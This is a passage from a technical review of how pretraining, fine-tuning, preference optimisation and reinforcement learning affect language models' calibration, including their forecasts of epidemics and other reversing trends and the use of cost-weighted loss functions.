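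Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model that can compute g at every step needs only a small extra computation to make this adjustment. They don't prove that training finds the adjustment. They predict that a base model will be calibrated on the meanings of its answers if it can work out from the question alone how those answers will be distributed, even if it can't identify the right one.

### The three predictions

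The tests used two sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. Models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths, after step-by-step reasoning.

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly, and nearly all of them were, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

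It gives no reason to expect calibration after training on anything other than log loss, and many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two.

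The third prediction is that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration even in a base model, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation. Base models were well calibrated on maths when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, yet many individual samples gave a different answer. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on competition problems.

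Nakkiran and colleagues tested this more directly by training small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. They did this for five base models and three answer styles on the school problems. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on predicted well. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it is a correlation among 15 cases, and most of the cases with poor predictions involved step-by-step reasoning, which could affect calibration in other ways.

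### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning applies log loss to example conversations, so the model's probabilities should move toward the frequencies in those conversations, which may differ from frequencies in the world. If the examples always respond the same way to a question whose answer is uncertain, a model with low log loss on those examples will respond that way too.

Post-training can change a model's behaviour considerably. Jang and colleagues asked models to choose at random with stated probabilities, then measured the average distance between each model's distribution and the stated one. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, it rose from 0.20 before fine-tuning to 0.45 after, and the developers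 say they fine-tuned that model without reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Extra training alone doesn't seem to be responsible. Qwen2.5-Coder, which received trillions of further tokens but no instruction tuning, had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

### Rewarding answers instead of probabilities

A model rewarded for right answers gets the most reward by always giving the likelier answer, as in the example of the biased coin. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance, and the model gives each answer that often. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.52 for this split and 0.60 for always answering A. Training therefore pushes the split toward 100/0, where the model's sampled confidence is 100% but its accuracy is 60%.

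The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model equals a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. With this penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and R the reward for response y, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives. In the example, A ends up with a probability of 65% if β is 1, 92% if β is 0.1, and 98.8% if β is 0.05. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as merely opposing a pressure that comes from the reward.

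The penalty preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers with the same expected reward, and it never reduces a possible answer's probability to exactly zero. But it doesn't preserve the size of small probabilities. If the starting model correctly gives B a 1 in 100 chance of being right on one question and a 1 in 1,000 chance on another, then with β at 0.1, the probability of answering B falls to about 1 in 1.8 million on the first question and 1 in 22 million on the second. The first probability is still higher than the second, but as estimates of the chance that B is right, both are roughly 20,000 times too low.

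DPO has a similar effect without a separate reward. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi_0(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)/\pi_0(y_l)}\right),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The loss depends only on how the ratio between the two responses' probabilities changes, so halving both probabilities leaves it the same. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026) point out in *CATTO* that this means nothing in the loss keeps either probability near its correct value.

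If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, the DPO loss is lowest when the model has multiplied the odds of A by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. At β = 0.1, this is a factor of 58, so a model that started at 60/40 ends at 98.9/1.1. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call the general problem preference collapse, meaning that the model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

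Reinforcement learning need not have this effect if the model responds with a probability and the reward is a proper score. Some researchers design such rewards to restore calibration, but the training algorithm can undo the benefit. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, used a log-score reward to train models to forecast yes-or-no outcomes. In a simulation with known probabilities, two standard algorithms gave an expected calibration error of 0.005 or less, while a third, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gave 0.239. GRPO pushed every forecast below 50% to 1%, the lowest allowed value, and every forecast above 50% to 99%.

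GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. Once the sampled forecasts cluster on the correct side of 50%, this division gives too little weight to the penalty for overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec's approximation implies that when forecasts cluster tightly at one value, GRPO favours a new forecast whose odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds of that value. If the true chance is 30% and the forecasts cluster there, GRPO favours 15.5%, and once they cluster at 15.5%, it favours 7.3%. Removing the division fixed the overconfidence in the simulation and when Qwen3-4B forecast the results of gene experiments.

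### Multiple-choice comparisons

According to Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI was the first to observe, in its 2023 report on GPT-4, that a well-calibrated base model became poorly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Xiao and colleagues found the same problem in several open models. On multiple-choice questions, preference-trained models had expected calibration errors of 14.22% to 20.10%. Further training reduced the errors to between 2.39% and 6.51%.

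Their remedy begins with supervised fine-tuning on questions from the relevant field. This greatly reduced the models' confidence in wrong answers and slightly increased it in right ones. Where that wasn't enough, they sorted the training questions by the model's confidence, calculated its accuracy at each level, and trained the model to match its confidence to that accuracy. The damage therefore seems reversible when there are plenty of questions with known answers, but rare disasters don't provide enough of them.

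*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It tested the post-trained versions in both plain text and the chat format, which marks who wrote each message. The expected calibration errors, calculated from the probabilities the models gave the answer letters, were as follows.

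| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Post-training accounts for most of the increase in calibration error, and the chat format for a smaller part. Accuracy rose in every case. Gemma 3 4B, the worst calibrated, was right 58% of the time in the chat format, so its error of 0.42 is what we would expect if it were nearly certain of every answer. The increase ranges from 0.05 to 0.36, which suggests that it depends heavily on how developers carry out post-training.

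### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Developers now often use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO and tested it on AIME, a US mathematics competition. Its average confidence, based on token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Accuracy also rose, so they measured overconfidence separately by counting only the bins in which confidence exceeded accuracy. That error grew from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence was there before this training.

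Ma and colleagues also show that, without a term that rewards variety, a model earns no more for keeping several correct responses than for keeping one. They present their argument as proof that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct response. That is too strong, because if a problem has three correct solutions, any mixture of them earns the full reward.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares three training methods on the same data, each starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen label or, for open questions, to "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct. The last column gives the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

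| Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Right answer ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 80.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 87.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 80.9% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 78.5% |

Reinforcement learning slightly reduced the calibration error here, but the starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and Xie and colleagues attribute the reduction to higher accuracy. The clearer result is that supervised training removed most of the error, while the other two methods did not. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so the supervised version was trained with log loss on a type of question also used in the test.

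The difference affects how much a user can adjust a model's behavior by changing a decision threshold. Xie and colleagues had the models look up a trivia question whenever their confidence fell below a chosen level. Raising that level from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions looked up from 1.6% to 83.5% for the supervised version. The share rose only from 25.0% to 30.6% for the starting model, because its confidence was nearly always close to 0% or 100%.

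A badly chosen reward does not always damage calibration measurably in a short training run. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and for sounding certain. The model's expected calibration error on 1,000 exam questions went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance could easily explain. The training was short and included a drift penalty, and the model initially tended to correct the wrong answers, so the result is weak evidence about longer training.

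### Confidence in a model's own responses

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question with one of the four possible answers, either in the user's message or in the model's own previous reply, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

The post-trained models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. They had not chosen most of these answers, because the researchers supplied all four in turn. The average difference in confidence was 16 percentage points for the probability of the word "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. Putting the answer in the user's message is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

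Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their total averaged 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Even if the right option always received 100%, a total of 198% would leave an average of 33% for each wrong one. Confidence in unlikely options was therefore much too high, whereas reward training tends to make a model produce them too rarely. Whether a model overestimates or underestimates an unlikely outcome can therefore depend on whether someone asks about it directly or samples the model's answers.

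### Disagreements about base models

Studies disagree about whether base models are well calibrated, often because they measure different things. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison of six models, the base versions had an average expected calibration error of 0.06 based on letter probabilities, but 0.39 based on the percentages they gave when asked. Next-token training directly scores the probability of the letter that follows "Answer:", but it scores a written percentage only as text, not as a probability. The post-trained versions were worse on both measures, at 0.22 and 0.61 in the chat format.

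Calibration also depends on the task. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be calibrated gave short answers to questions resembling their training data. In the random-choice tests by Jang and colleagues, even the base models missed the targets by 0.19 to 0.24 on average. Base models also did badly when Cao, Valiant and Liang had them write long passages.

Researchers also use the word "base" in different ways. Ma and colleagues report calibration errors above 0.3 for all the "base models" they tested on competition maths. Their main example is Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, which belongs to the post-trained release, so "base" there means the model before their own training. In an example from Parikh and colleagues, DPO also started from a model that had already had further training, in this case a supervised model. That model was already poorly calibrated, so DPO raised the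 error only from 18.10% to 19.45%.

### Probabilities below 1%

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a model's confidence in the answer it chose. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that their theory doesn't extend to the whole distribution over answers, because the number of possible corrections becomes too large for a model to learn from data. Their measurements are also too coarse to estimate small probabilities. With 50 samples, the smallest nonzero frequency is 2%, and an answer with a 1 in 1,000 chance doesn't appear at all 95% of the time.

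The other studies have similar limits. The most probable of four options always has at least a quarter of their combined probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they used the probabilities of all four options, which would include some small ones. But their error figure of 0.42 seems to cover only the chosen answer, because a model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would have an error of only about 0.21 when averaged over four options. Bereket and Leskovec allowed no forecast below 1%, which is 100 times too high for a 1 in 10,000 risk.

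During reinforcement learning, a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is rarely sampled, so it is seldom rewarded even if it would lead to a good answer. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that rewarding correct responses reinforces each token in proportion to its current probability. Penalising wrong responses also favours the most probable token, because most of the probability taken from the penalised tokens goes to tokens that were already probable. A model may therefore stop producing correct alternatives even though the reward doesn't require it.

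Experiments are consistent with this account. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning and found fewer distinct solutions afterward in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training and 22 after. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that correct solutions that were initially improbable tended to become even less probable.

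The model may still be able to complete solutions it has stopped producing on its own. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems made models less likely to begin an alternative solution but did not impair their ability to finish one. When the researchers inserted a suitable first step into failed attempts, the model reached a valid solution 17.6% of the time.

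Developers have reasons to keep some improbable tokens. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that training systematically eliminated useful ones, and that protecting them raised accuracy by 2.66 percentage points. But *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) cites other work in which improbable tokens caused updates large enough to destabilise training.

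All of these experiments measure how often a model writes something while solving a problem, not its estimate of a rare event's probability. A model that no longer writes an unusual proof could still give a sensible figure for the risk of a fire, just as GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 distribution that it couldn't sample from. One comparison of base and post-trained Llama models uses forecasts of real events, but most of the other comparisons use exam questions, trivia or maths.

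*Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) compared the total probability that three translation systems gave to their least likely tokens with how often those tokens were correct. Two systems gave them too little probability and one gave them too much. None of the before-and-after studies here repeats this check on a modern language model.

Newer methods can estimate very small probabilities, but like Angell and colleagues' method, they apply to a model's outputs, not its forecasts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares several of these methods on outputs too rare to observe by random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds a family of proper scores for judging such estimates across many orders of magnitude.

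## Forecasts scored against what happened

Forecasting is the most direct test of what models predict about high-stakes events, because evaluators can score a forecast once they know the outcome. Most such tests ask yes-or-no questions. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked for ranges instead and found that more capable models often made worse forecasts when a period of fast growth ended.

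### Scoring a range

They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model saw the history of some quantity and gave five quantiles for its future value. If a model's 90% quantile for measles cases is 1,000, the model gives a 90% chance that there will be at most 1,000 cases. Merrill and colleagues joined the quantiles with straight lines to get a full forecast, then calculated the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

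$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dz.$$

F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most z, and y is its actual value. The bracketed indicator is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each z, the squared term is the Brier score for whether the quantity will be at most z. CRPS adds up these scores over every possible z. It is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better.

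Suppose 200 cases occur. One forecast gave 200 cases a 90% chance and 1,000 cases a 10% chance. Its penalty is 0.1² at every z between 200 and 1,000, so its CRPS is 800 × 0.01, or 8. A second forecast also gave 200 cases a 90% chance but put the other 10% on 100,000 cases, so its CRPS is 99,800 × 0.01, or 998.

Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from standard benchmarks. They calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this index and their ranking by average forecasting score. A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

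### Games, epidemics and straight lines

The first test used Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build empires. Merrill and colleagues ran games between computer players, stopped each one partway and gave the models a report of about 350 lines on the state of the game. The models forecast six quantities, such as a civilisation's treasury and population. The games were new, so no model could have seen the outcomes in training.

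The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. At the longest horizon, it was negative for treasury, territory, population and number of cities, all of which often fell. It was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score, which has a limited range. Only the treasury result was statistically significant on its own.

To find the cause, they simulated 50 epidemics. The number of new infections each day was βSI/N, where S is the number of people who could still catch the disease, I the number infected, N the population and β the transmission rate. Cases grew exponentially at first. Between day 70 and day 149, a public-health intervention cut β by 30% to 70%, and cases eventually peaked and fell. The models saw 60 days of unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

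More capable models did worse on these epidemics, with a correlation of −0.62. They did better on control series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop (+0.61), so a sudden drop alone was not enough to reverse the ranking. Merrill and colleagues did not test fast growth that continues, where extrapolating the growth would presumably help.

### Real series

The pattern also appeared in several sets of historical data, again without labels.

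| Data | Forecast horizon | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | 30–210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices, 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12–48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles, 1,339 state seasons | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles, 1,339 state seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Influenza, 50 recent US regional seasons | Pooled | +0.14 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because their growth had reversed. Selecting series by their outcome can make even a calibrated forecaster look bad, as can sorting patients by their true disease.

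The measles data don't have this problem, because they include every US state season from 1928 to 1962 that met basic quality rules, whether the epidemic was mild or severe. The models saw 12 weeks of case counts, starting from the late-summer low. The result is less certain than the number of seasons suggests, because the correlation is across only about 28 models. Leaving out three Mistral models weakened the 16-week correlation from −0.40 to −0.20, and a correlation of −0.20 could be due to chance. The game result held up better. When Merrill and colleagues kept only the most capable model from each release family, the correlation strengthened from −0.42 to −0.68.

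Most of the models used little or no reasoning on the historical and synthetic series. When three of the most capable models repeated 300 measles forecasts with extended reasoning, their scores at 16 and 20 weeks barely changed.

Before testing either disease, Merrill and colleagues predicted that the effect would appear only when growth was explosive and might reverse. They found no significant effect for influenza, either in recent data or in epidemics from 1919 to 1951, though they tested only seven models on the older epidemics. They attribute this to influenza's milder growth. The null result counts against the idea that models are simply bad at forecasting diseases in general.

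Reversals were common in these tests. The treasury fell more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games, and every measles epidemic ends. The highest quantile was 90%, so the study measures how well models handle 1-in-10 outcomes rather than 1-in-10,000 risks.

### Which way the forecasts were wrong

Scoring each quantile separately shows where the errors were. For a 90% quantile q and an outcome y, the penalty is

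$$0.9\,(y-q)\ \text{ if } y\ge q,\qquad 0.1\,(q-y)\ \text{ if } y<q.$$

For the four game quantities that often fell, the correlation for the 90% quantile went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. The correlation for the 10% quantile changed little. More capable models extrapolated growth further, which raised the top of their ranges, and they gave too little weight to a reversal. When growth reversed, their upper quantiles were far too high. Their ranges were wider than those of weaker models, so the error did not come from overly narrow ranges.

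However, more capable models did not generally overstate the upper tail. Upper quantiles were usually too low. About 90% of outcomes should fall below the 90% quantile, but averaged across models, only 61% did in the games and 21% did for measles at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to the right frequency.

They still had worse average scores because some of their overshoots were enormous. If there are 3,000 cases, a 90% quantile of 1,000 has a penalty of 1,800, while one of 100,000 has a penalty of 9,700. For measles forecasts at 16 weeks, three Mistral models had an average CRPS of about 400 cases. For o4-mini and two other models, it was above 100,000.

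The harm from these errors depends on who uses the forecast. A mortgage lender loses money when house prices stop rising and fall, so overestimating the chance of continued growth is dangerous. A hospital preparing for measles suffers more from expecting too few patients than too many. It might do better with a model that usually comes closer to the right upper limit, even if it occasionally gives an absurd one that staff can recognise.

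### Why yes-or-no scores missed the problem

In the example with 200 cases, suppose someone had asked whether there would be more than 500. Both forecasts gave this a 10% chance, so both have a Brier score of 0.01, although their CRPS differs by a factor of more than 100. Log loss on the exact number of cases is also the same for both, at 0.105, because it depends only on the probability each forecast gave to what happened, not on how far away the remaining probability lies.

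The same thing happened with real forecasts. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the games, with a correlation of +0.45. To rule out an effect of the question format, Merrill and colleagues converted the quantile forecasts for the four unstable game quantities into probabilities of exceeding the typical outcome. More capable models did better on the Brier scores of those probabilities (a correlation of +0.50) but worse on the CRPS of the same forecasts (−0.51).

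Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring whole distributions or asking yes-or-no questions at several high thresholds. Those thresholds may need to be very high. For measles at 16 weeks, they tried thresholds from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, and more capable models had better Brier scores at every one. The large CRPS penalties came from probability placed far above nearly all actual outcomes.

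Neither score is right for every purpose. A hospital that will open an extra ward if cases exceed 500 needs only the probability of that happening. A hospital that orders supplies in proportion to the forecast needs to know how high the number could go, and would waste money if the forecast were far too high.

### Telling the models what the numbers were

Labels should help, because someone who knows that a series shows COVID-19 cases also knows that epidemics end. When the prompt named the country and start date, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Some of that improvement could come from recall, since the case counts were public before most of these models were trained. Labels also raised the correlation by 0.86 for housing, 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the synthetic epidemics, but had no effect for hyperinflation.

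Missing knowledge doesn't explain the hyperinflation result. When asked directly what was happening in each economy, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but still followed the trend. Its median forecast was about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue improved the housing forecasts, but improved the hyperinflation forecasts only slightly and the COVID-19 forecasts not at all.

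Forecasting systems in ordinary use can also search for news and combine several models. Metaculus, a forecasting site, compared a team of leading bots with ten professional forecasters in early 2026. The bots did slightly better on the 21 numeric questions, though Metaculus warns that the sample is small. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. That number doesn't grow explosively, so the result doesn't contradict the findings on epidemics.

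### Separating scale from post-training

Merrill and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on 100 new synthetic epidemics and 100 straight-line series. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so all four models received just a list of numbers and continued it ten times. The table gives the CRPS 210 days ahead. The trimmed mean leaves out the top and bottom 10% of series.

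| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 5.3 |
| 70B post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million | 6.4 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.4 |
| 405B post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 |

Scale and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them worst. Post-training increased the CRPS more than tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. At 16 days ahead, it did so on none of them. The simulated populations never exceeded a million people, so the forecasts with the largest errors were physically impossible, but the models had no information about that limit.

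The comparison doesn't identify which part of post-training caused the decline, since Meta released no versions from the intermediate stages. The chat models also received a list of numbers with no instructions or chat format, which is not how people normally use them.

The base models are the most informative part of the study about log loss, because all the other models had gone through post-training and most of the forecasts were stated numbers, which next-token training scores only as text. Larger base models normally have lower log loss, but the larger one did worse here, so a lower average loss doesn't guarantee better forecasts of a reversal.

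But this is weak evidence that log loss gave the models the wrong probabilities. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting which numbers usually follow such a list in text. If most lists of rapidly growing numbers keep growing, a model could match its training text perfectly and still forecast epidemics badly. The sampling settings also made probable tokens more likely and excluded the least probable ones, which may have removed some reversals that had some probability under the base models.

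### Ordinary forecasting questions

Models look better calibrated on the yes-or-no questions that forecasting sites usually ask. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions, with news summaries provided. The models were typically overconfident, especially about events they rated likely. Qwen3-32B assigned probabilities close to 100% to events that happened about half the time. Calibration seemed reasonably good for events with a chance below 10%.

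*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, 76% of them in sports. Five representative models had expected calibration errors of 0.041 to 0.067, compared with 0.069 for the market prices. The best-calibrated of all 23 models, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. But the prompts included market prices, so some of this calibration may have come from the traders.

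The results on ForecastBench, a benchmark that adds new questions every two weeks, raise the same difficulty. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The comparison uses human forecasts from 2024 and doesn't measure calibration separately. The institute planned to add quantile questions in the fall of 2026.

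About half of the questions come from prediction platforms, and systems on the main leaderboard can see the current market forecast. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) showed by calculation that, as of August 11, no entrant had reliably beaten the market forecast it received.

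*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier studies finding that stated forecasts are often overconfident without such help. Training on actual outcomes can reduce expected calibration error, which fell from 0.174 to 0.0525 in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026).

Few of the questions on these benchmarks appear to have true probabilities below 1%, since forecasting sites mostly ask about events whose outcomes are in doubt. Exceptions include a ForecastBench question on whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The Kalshi events may include more such cases, because each had about 53 possible outcomes on average, but Yang and colleagues' calibration diagrams group all forecasts from 0 to 10% together.

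Even if a tenth of Lu's questions had a true probability of 1 in 1,000, there would be a 95% chance that none of those events happened. If none did, forecasts that were too low would score slightly better than accurate ones.

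## Training with losses weighted by cost

If a model gives a fire and a misprint the same probability, log loss penalizes it equally when either one happens. A common remedy is outcome weighting, which multiplies the penalty for some outcomes by a factor based on how harmful they are. If missing a case of pneumonia does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, a developer can make every pneumonia case count 99 times in the loss.

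Outcome weighting is a method of cost-sensitive learning, whose basic theory Charles Elkan set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). According to *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), Elkan started from the idea that it can be right to act as if an outcome will occur even when another outcome is more probable. Costs can enter through the weights used in training or through the decision threshold applied to the finished model's forecasts. Elkan worked out how to convert one into the other, and conjectured that putting costs into training would make little difference.

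### How weights change the best forecast

Suppose an event has true probability p and a model forecasts q. If training multiplies the penalty by w whenever the event happens, the expected loss is

$$-wp\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the forecast with the lowest expected loss:

$$q=\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}.$$

Weighting multiplies the odds in the best forecast by w. A risk of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so a weight of 99 makes the odds even and the best forecast 50%. With the same weight, the best forecast is 9% for a risk of 0.1% and 92% for a risk of 10%.

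Anyone who knows the weight can recover the true probability with

$$p=\frac{q}{q+w(1-q)}.$$

The weighted forecast exceeds 50% exactly when the true probability exceeds 1/(1 + w). With a weight of w = 99, a doctor who treats patients whenever the weighted forecast is above 50% treats the same patients as one who treats them whenever the true probability is above 1%.

For the warehouse owner, a needless inspection wastes $1,000, and a missed fire costs $50 million minus the $1,000 saved. The ratio of these costs is 49,999, which gives the same threshold as before, 1 in 50,000. If the true chance of a fire is 1 in 10,000, a model trained with that ratio as the weight on fires should output 83%. The owner correctly orders the inspection, but an insurer who took the 83% for a probability would set the premium about 8,000 times too high.

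If a model learns everything it can from its data, weights and thresholds lead to the same decisions. A threshold is more convenient because each user can choose one without retraining the model. Weights are therefore worth using only if they change what an imperfect model learns.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Weighted log loss isn't a proper scoring rule, because the best forecast under it is no longer the true probability. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that multiplying any proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome has the same effect. If the true density of outcomes is g(y) and the weight is w(y), the best forecast has a density proportional to w(y)g(y).

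An extreme case is a weight of 1 on disasters and 0 on everything else. People do something similar when they judge forecasters only after a disaster has happened, and under that rule forecasters score best by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, but they were later acquitted.

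A simulation in the paper shows that such a test can rank a much worse forecaster first. The outcomes follow a bell curve centred on zero. One forecaster knows part of what determines each outcome and always gives the right distribution given that information. Another, the "extremist", shifts each of those forecasts upward by 2.5. Over 10,000 cases, the average log loss is 1.22 for the first forecaster and 5.90 for the extremist. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, it is 2.30 for the first and 1.88 for the extremist.

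The ranking doesn't reverse when outcomes are highly predictable, because a good forecaster then anticipates the extreme ones, but rare disasters are seldom that predictable. Some weighted scores remain proper, and the first forecaster again ranks higher under those.

### Chest X-rays and image recognition

Autor and colleagues tested whether weighting the loss helps an imperfect model learn what matters. They trained a standard 121-layer image network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with no finding. In each experiment, they gave one of four conditions 99 times the weight of every other label. They also trained a vision transformer, which applies the design behind language models to images, on two collections of everyday pictures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For these, they gave the extra weight to the hardest class, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100.

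Each experiment compared two methods, with five training runs for each. One method trained on the weighted loss. The other trained on ordinary log loss, then multiplied each class's probability by its weight and rescaled the results to add up to 1. The table shows the average weighted loss on test images, where lower is better. It also shows a score for correct final classifications, weighted the same way, where higher is better.

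| Class with extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights added later | Score, weights in training | Score, weights added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
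| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adding the weights later gave a lower weighted loss in every row than training on that loss. Except for infiltration, the worst of the five runs with later weights had a lower loss than the best of the five with weights in training. The result was similar when Autor and colleagues weighted every X-ray label by its rarity, with a loss of 0.696 for later weights and 0.723 for weights in training.

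The weights do have to enter somewhere. For pneumonia, ordinary forecasts without any adjustment had a higher weighted loss than those from weighted training.

The effect on decisions was smaller. The classification scores were tied for cardiomegaly and infiltration, and nearly tied for cats. Each figure comes from the point in training where a run did best on the test images, which inflates the results for both methods. For pneumonia, however, the later adjustment was ahead throughout training in every run. None of the experiments involved a language model.

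### Whether weights weaken the incentive to learn

Autor and colleagues explain the result by noting that a loss rewards a network both for learning to tell cases apart and for choosing a good forecast given what it has learned. Weighting the loss gives the right reward for choosing a forecast, but it can reduce the reward for learning to tell cases apart.

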